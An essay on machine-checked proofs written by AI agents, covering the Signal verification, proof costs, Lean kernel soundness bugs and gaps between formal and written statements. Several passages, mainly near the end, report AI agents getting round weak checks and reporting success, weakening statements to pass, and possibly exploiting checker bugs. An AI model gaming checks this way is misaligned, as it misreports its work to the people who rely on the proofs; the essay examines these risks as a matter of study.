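A team of nine at Google DeepMind and Google chose a narrower target but proved much stronger properties of it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of `libsignal`, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. They proved these properties in machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors.

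Signal's protocol has two main parts. In the handshake, two devices agree on a secret key. Afterwards, a procedure called a ratchet keeps replacing that key. A simple ratchet computes each key from the previous one with a function *H* that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and deletes the old key:

$$k_{n+1} = H(k_n)$$

A thief who steals $k_5$ can compute $k_6$ but not $k_4$, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy. To become secure again after the theft, the devices must mix in new secrets that the thief doesn't know, which gives post-compromise security. Signal's ratchet is designed to provide both. But an error in the code, such as reusing an old key, can destroy these properties even if the protocol is sound.

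An agent guided by people wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's core checked it against the approved specification. The proofs total about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for machine instructions. (The announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives the length of the proofs as more than three million lines.) The 26,000 lines are 0.4% of the proofs' length but would fill 520 pages at 50 lines per page.

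EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that the agents marked roughly 1% of the codebase for closer human review. The harness was a small command-line program that uses `libsignal` to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proofs don't cover key generation or the rest of the library.

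The proofs also make assumptions about cryptography, which differ between two groups. The symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. The computational proofs are more realistic. They allow an attacker with an ordinary computer to guess and calculate, and assume only that certain basic operations are hard to break. The researchers' proof that the handshake stays secret from an attacker with a quantum computer is symbolic, so it relies on the stronger assumption of perfect encryption. Neither group of proofs would reveal a mathematical weakness in the encryption itself.

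The team tested its specifications by restoring two past bugs. For both buggy versions, it obtained machine-checked proofs that the program violates one of the symbolic security theorems. This is more informative than a failed proof attempt, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about them in advance.

Earlier proofs about Signal established less but were easier to keep up to date. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about the core of Signal's new post-quantum code. These run automatically whenever engineers change the code, so the engineers find out if a change could make the program stop with an error. AlphaProof Code's theorems are about one executable, so a new version of `libsignal`, which compiles to different machine code, needs new or repaired proofs.

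### Other proofs about compiled programs

Leip and his colleagues began work on x86 in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on October 30. They proved that if a small program linked with glibc reaches its main function, it always ends in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash before that point. Start-up is a large part of the difficulty, because glibc typically executes about ten times as many different instructions before the main function as musl does on RISC-V. The theorem also assumes one specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory.

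Operating systems are harder to verify because several processes share the same memory and devices. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped verify xv6, a small kernel for teaching, down to the bytes of its compiled image. The proofs show that the kernel doesn't crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. They don't show that every process eventually makes progress, or that one process can't spy on another. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal processor model that the proofs rely on.

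The proofs about lean-zip, a version of zlib written and verified in Lean, don't cover its machine code. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing lean-zip revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

### The cost of a proof

Before AI agents, the standard example of a large verified system was seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or half a working day and 23 lines of proof for every line of C. According to Lim and colleagues, the kernel itself took about two person-years to build, a tenth of the time for the proof. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

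| Software | Who wrote the proof | Time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | 20 person-years |
| curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library | People | 3 people for 5 months |
| Borrow checker of the Move programming language | People with AI | 27 working days |
| Program using `libsignal` | AI agents, guided by people | 4 weeks |

The third row comes from Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean. It estimates that the same proof would have taken five to six months without AI. The times are not directly comparable because the programs and properties differ. The figure for Signal is also calendar time. The nine researchers spent at most about eight person-months on it, assuming they all worked full-time. This excludes the computing cost and any earlier work on the tools.

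*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gave an AI system the specifications of the main functions in the cryptographic library curve25519-dalek, along with a set of trusted facts about arithmetic. The system then constructed a new proof of the library, which three people had spent five months verifying. The researchers withheld the existing proof and checked that the system had not recovered it from the project's version history. The system also verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher.

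*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that verification cost an average of a few dollars per line of Rust. Agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for about 5,100 theorems. If a year of a specialist's time costs $150,000, the proof of seL4 cost about $345 per line of C, or roughly a hundred times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because a kernel is harder to verify than most cryptographic routines and a few dollars per line may not cover the time of the people who wrote the specifications and tools. Even so, differences in accounting are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

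The proofs have not become shorter. The agents' Lean proofs are wordier than those people write, and the RISC-V proofs need more lines per machine instruction than seL4's needed per line of C. Length mattered a great deal when people had to write every line. Now it mainly increases the computing bill, and Lim and colleagues say the token cost of generating proofs still has to come down.

### Who still has to read the code

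Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. For most software, he argued, bugs used to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Language models change this because they can write proofs. It does no harm if they make things up, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. He also thinks generated code makes proofs more necessary. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and he expects programmers will eventually stop looking at generated code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces.

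The 2026 cases strongly support the economic part of this argument. Kleppmann wrote that a specialist still had to guide each proof and that full automation might follow in a few years. Within a year, agents were writing proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long that nobody needed to read. The programmer Alperen Keles, who has argued for testing alongside proof, writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that AI has made verification mainstream.

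These cases give much less support to the idea that nobody has to read the code. People wrote the `libsignal` code and most of the libraries, so the cases provide little evidence about generated programs. Where Claude did change the code, the researchers logged and audited the changes even though they had a proof for each patched program.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) tests the idea more directly. AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification, and proved properties of the software. The proofs eliminated whole classes of errors, but some defects survived. One encoder for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one of the possible settings. In another program, the code that derives keys swapped two things and still passed every check. The researchers write of such a defect that "the relevant property had never been specified". In one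 case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

Kleppmann expects the challenge to move to writing the specification, which he says is much easier than writing a proof by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that this is now the bottleneck. But Kleppmann's comparison with a compiler holds only if the specification determines everything the user cares about in the generated code. Programmers can ignore machine code because the source code already determines what the program should do.

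The published standard for ChaCha20 fixes the output for every input, so a user who has a proof that the code conforms to it doesn't need to read the code to know that its results are right. Most software has no standard this complete. In 2026, for example, Anthropic moved the service through which customers reach Claude from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that users of such systems often rely on quirks that no test covers, and that it is hard to write a definition of "correct" that includes them all. The company compared the new service with the old one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down the differences.

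## What a checked proof still takes on trust

The trusted base of a machine-checked proof includes the checker, the logic it implements, the software it runs on and the formal statement. In 2026, AI models became good at finding faults in proof checkers and began to write proofs too long for anyone to read, so people started to examine each part more closely.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

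The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

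*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains the bug. Lean users can define new data types, which can have parameters, such as "integers" in "list of integers". A definition can also be nested, like that of a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles nested definitions by generating an auxiliary type, but a parameter that appeared nowhere in the data was missing from that type, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an ill-formed expression in that parameter and prove `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and from that prove anything, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

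On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later. De Moura describes the fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory, and names no genuine theorem that depended on it. An ordinary proof would be unlikely to trigger the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what users write into a form the kernel can check, catches the ill-formed expression. An attacker has to bypass the front end with a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. When some people suggested restricting such programs, de Moura replied that an attacker could also tamper with compiled files or memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

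It was the second such bug in a week. The July 22 release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describe another, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tools like Dafny rely on much more code, because they usually accept an SMT solver's result without a proof that a small kernel could check. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in a popular solver. The company found and fixed it while testing its own verifier for zero-knowledge programs, and warns that the bug could have invalidated proofs about such programs.

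### A second checker

Nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's. It checked the parameter that the kernel missed, but failed to verify a type name in a different kind of expression. Its maintainer had fixed this a week before Gopinathan's report, and the disproof passed only an older version. Kumar's proof combined the two bugs by using an expression that the kernel never inspected and the old nanoda accepted.

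Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against relying on independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) he writes that he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Rechecking also takes more storage, because the system must keep every proof in full.

Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had searched the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. This only partly answers Paulson, because nobody had presented a false theorem based on these bugs. It does show that the two programs tend to have different bugs. That makes a second checker useful, because an honest mistake would get past both only by coincidence. But an attacker can write a proof that combines two known bugs, as Kumar's did,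 so users need current versions of both checkers.

### Proving the checker correct

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (October 2026), de Moura announced a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, types correspond to sets and proofs to elements of those sets. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche's algorithm can never accept a proof of it. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds, which is fast enough for everyday use.

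The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle undermine the proof. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency.

Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if a mild extension of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. The extension adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sizes. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) establishes the stronger result that the two systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Most claims about a program's outputs can be stated in second-order arithmetic if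 we encode inputs and outputs as numbers. For such claims, anyone who trusts the extended set theory has no further reason to doubt Lean's logic.

The proof covers con-leche's source code but not Lean's compiler or runtime, which might contain bugs. Breitner therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Both versions would accept an invalid proof only if it exploited faults in two unrelated compilers or runtimes.

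Runtime bugs do occur. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem. This happened because the function that extracts part of a string went wrong when the starting position was extremely large. Ilunga stresses that the kernel's rules were not at fault.

### What a machine can catch

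In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. In response, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists four questions to ask before trusting AI-written Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as follows: Does the formal statement match the written one? Does the code compile? Does it use only the stated axioms? Does a second kernel also accept the proof?

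A computer can answer the last three, though it may need to be a large one. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory compiling it. He succeeded on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The question about axioms matters because anyone can add one:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem surprising : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
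```

Lean accepts the theorem because it follows from the axiom. The command `#print axioms surprising` reveals the trick by listing `shortcut`. An ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms. An unfinished proof also appears in the list, even if it is in another file.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The table also lists the faults that none of these checks can find.

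| Fault | What finds it |
|---|---|
| The theorem's own proof is unfinished | Lean's check marks |
| The theorem relies on an unfinished proof elsewhere or an added axiom | The list of axioms |
| Some code added the theorem without a kernel check | Replaying the stored proofs through the kernel |
| Submitted code changes how Lean reads the statement | Comparator |
| The kernel has a bug | An independent checker without a matching bug |
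| The statement or a definition is misleading | A person who reads it |

Comparator checks Lean proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem in a separate, trusted file. According to the instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, the user also lists the axioms the proof may use. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles. It then exports the proof, replays it outside the sandbox, and checks that it proves exactly the statement in the trusted file.

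Comparator doesn't protect against every kernel bug. The notes for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) say that the bug behind the Collatz disproof could be exploited even with comparator. Lean Language Reference notes on a later release mention other bugs that got past comparator unless the user ran nanoda alongside it.

### What only a reader can catch

The following code passes every check in the table except the last:

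```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop := n ≥ 1
theorem one_is_prime : IsPrime 1 := Nat.le_refl 1
```

The theorem is true under this definition, which has nothing to do with prime numbers. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven small files, six of them deceptive. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six, and replaying the proofs exposed another. The other three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automated check.

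Honest authors can make similar mistakes. The Xena post gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that reads naturally:

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would notice the mistake. But trying to prove the statement would not reveal a mistake that made it too weak. For example, if it covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true and far easier to prove, since Fermat settled that case.

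Ruling out such slips can take a lot of reading. In 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and an AI wrote the library that contains them. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. The post calls the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against errors that would make the theorem false, but weak evidence against errors that make it easier to prove.

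Sometimes a reader can see that a checked proof doesn't cover a claim just by comparing the claim with the statement in the code. For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Artificial Wasteland, a small website, found the same kind of mismatch in its own work. Six checkers accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

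### The written proof of the Navier-Stokes theorem

Even when the formal theorem matches the written one, the two proofs may differ. In 2026, OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time, both as a long paper and as a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem but object that the code doesn't check the argument in OpenAI's paper.

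Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of how this can happen. A student wants to show that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for $x \ge -1$, and factors it as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This is wrong, since at $x = 0$ the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so Lean's acceptance of that proof doesn't show that the student's argument is valid.

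They found two mismatches in the Navier-Stokes proof. One concerns an equation $N\varphi = F$, where *N* takes a derivative in a fixed direction and *F* is a smooth function on a two-dimensional torus with average 0. The paper and the Lean code bound the solution $\varphi = N^{-1}F$ as follows:

$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\, \|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\, \|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

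The norm $\|\cdot\|_{C^r}$ is the largest value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order *r* reaches. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of *F*. Both proofs split *F* into waves with frequencies *k* and add up their contributions, which shrink like $(1+|k|)^{-3}$ in the paper and $(1+|k|)^{-4}$ in Lean. In two dimensions any exponent above 2 makes such a sum finite, so the paper's step looks sound, given its earlier estimates. But Lean did not check that step, so a mathematician who reuses the stronger bound relies on the written argument alone.

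The other mismatch is larger. The paper bounds a term involving the pressure using one measure of the local velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply the velocity changes, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they do not claim that it contains an error.

The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians usually also want to understand why it is true. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself.

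### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation into Lean. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial *p* with whole-number coefficients and defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which

$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets $r = 1/(n+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. The remark is trivial, but it only makes sense if *n* exists. For $p = x_1 + x_2 - n$ it doesn't, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ is always a solution. Lean nevertheless accepts a natural-looking translation, because its function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The translation then has *r* = 1, and the identity holds.

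They argue that a faithful translator would have to refuse in such cases. They prove that if *k* is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether *n* exists, even with an oracle that solves the halting problem. More elaborate definitions give problems at every higher level of difficulty. This is what they mean by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

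The theorem applies to a translator that must reach a verdict on every possible text. It does not cover a translator that can answer "unknown", or one that turns the existence of *n* into a separate claim for somebody to prove. Most mathematical texts also show that a number exists before they use it. The theorem does not explain the Navier-Stokes mismatches either, which probably have a simpler cause that Bastounis and colleagues also describe. If an AI keeps revising a Lean proof until Lean accepts it, nothing in the procedure ensures that the proof still matches the written argument.

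AI systems often mistranslate statements as well as proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5% of its formal versions of graduate-level statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another example, an AI had to formalize the false step "3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>x+2</sup> = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>x</sup> = 5, so the assumption is contradictory and the false conclusion becomes provable.

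Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. It reported success for 56% of the target statements in one textbook, but a Lean user who went through that book could not find a statement without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful to the originals.

### Which properties of which system?

Keles wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and to state which properties of a system they have verified. He starts by contrasting a proof with a bug report, which claims that a program fails on some input. If a program looks for the largest number in a list but wrongly starts from 0, the report can give the list −3, −5 and the result 0, and anyone can confirm the bug in seconds. A proof covers all inputs, so no such quick test can confirm it, and a mistake in the definitions, the checker or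 the description of the system can invalidate it.

Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the general specification from the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd, so a proof about it would not have ruled out mistakes in Etcd's own code.

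People used to call the CompCert compiler and the seL4 kernel "formally verified" without causing much confusion. Keles explains that the developers' reputations depended on proving something substantial, reviewers examined the work at length, and others built on it. Even so, both had bugs. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by 10 and the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps 1,000, which is far more than reviewers can examine that closely. He also thinks some software, such as a user interface, has no single notion of correctness to verify.

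One answer is that the trusted parts are small and shared by many proofs. The same kernel checks every Lean proof, so a single bug report protects all its users. Developers have also written many alternative checkers, and a public comparison site now lists 36 checkers in total. A bug in a checker is also easy to demonstrate. Gopinathan's short proof of `False` was the kind of bug report that Keles trusts. A formal description of a processor can serve thousands of proofs about compiled programs, and each new project is another chance to find mistakes in it.

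This answer works well for checkers, logics and processor models, and fairly well for Mathlib's definitions, which human experts check and many people use. It does not help with a statement that somebody wrote for one theorem, or with thousands of lines of new definitions that an AI wrote to express that statement. Keles's proposal is most useful here, because a precise list of the verified properties shows a reader which statements to examine.

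### When the author is an opaque model

Who wrote a proof matters only if the checker is imperfect. An honest author is unlikely to trigger a bug like the one behind the Collatz disproof, but a model whose training rewards accepted proofs might search for one.

*Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group and recommends always checking them with comparator. Openwall (2026), a site that publishes security notices, quotes de Moura's comment on the Collatz disproof: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

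An AI agent that can exploit a bug in Lean won't necessarily do so unprompted. Breitner, who follows these incidents closely, writes in *Riemann con leche* (December 2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless somebody explicitly asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. His experience can't show how future models will behave, and coding agents have already cheated on tests without being told to.

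A model can avoid a hard proof without exploiting a kernel bug, by weakening the statement it has to prove. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to do this. Comparator prevents it if a person wrote the statement and checked its definitions before the model began. If the model also supplied the definitions, someone has to read them.

Neither precaution requires understanding the model's activations. Interpretability might reveal that a model is searching for a loophole, but a monitor's failure to find anything is much weaker evidence than agreement among several up-to-date checkers.

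The same concern applies to con-leche, because Claude wrote its consistency proof. If Claude had exploited a bug in the official kernel, the proof would be worthless. Breitner supervised the work, and anyone can recheck the proof with a human-written checker such as nanoda. In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and the Lean community used con-leche to check it.
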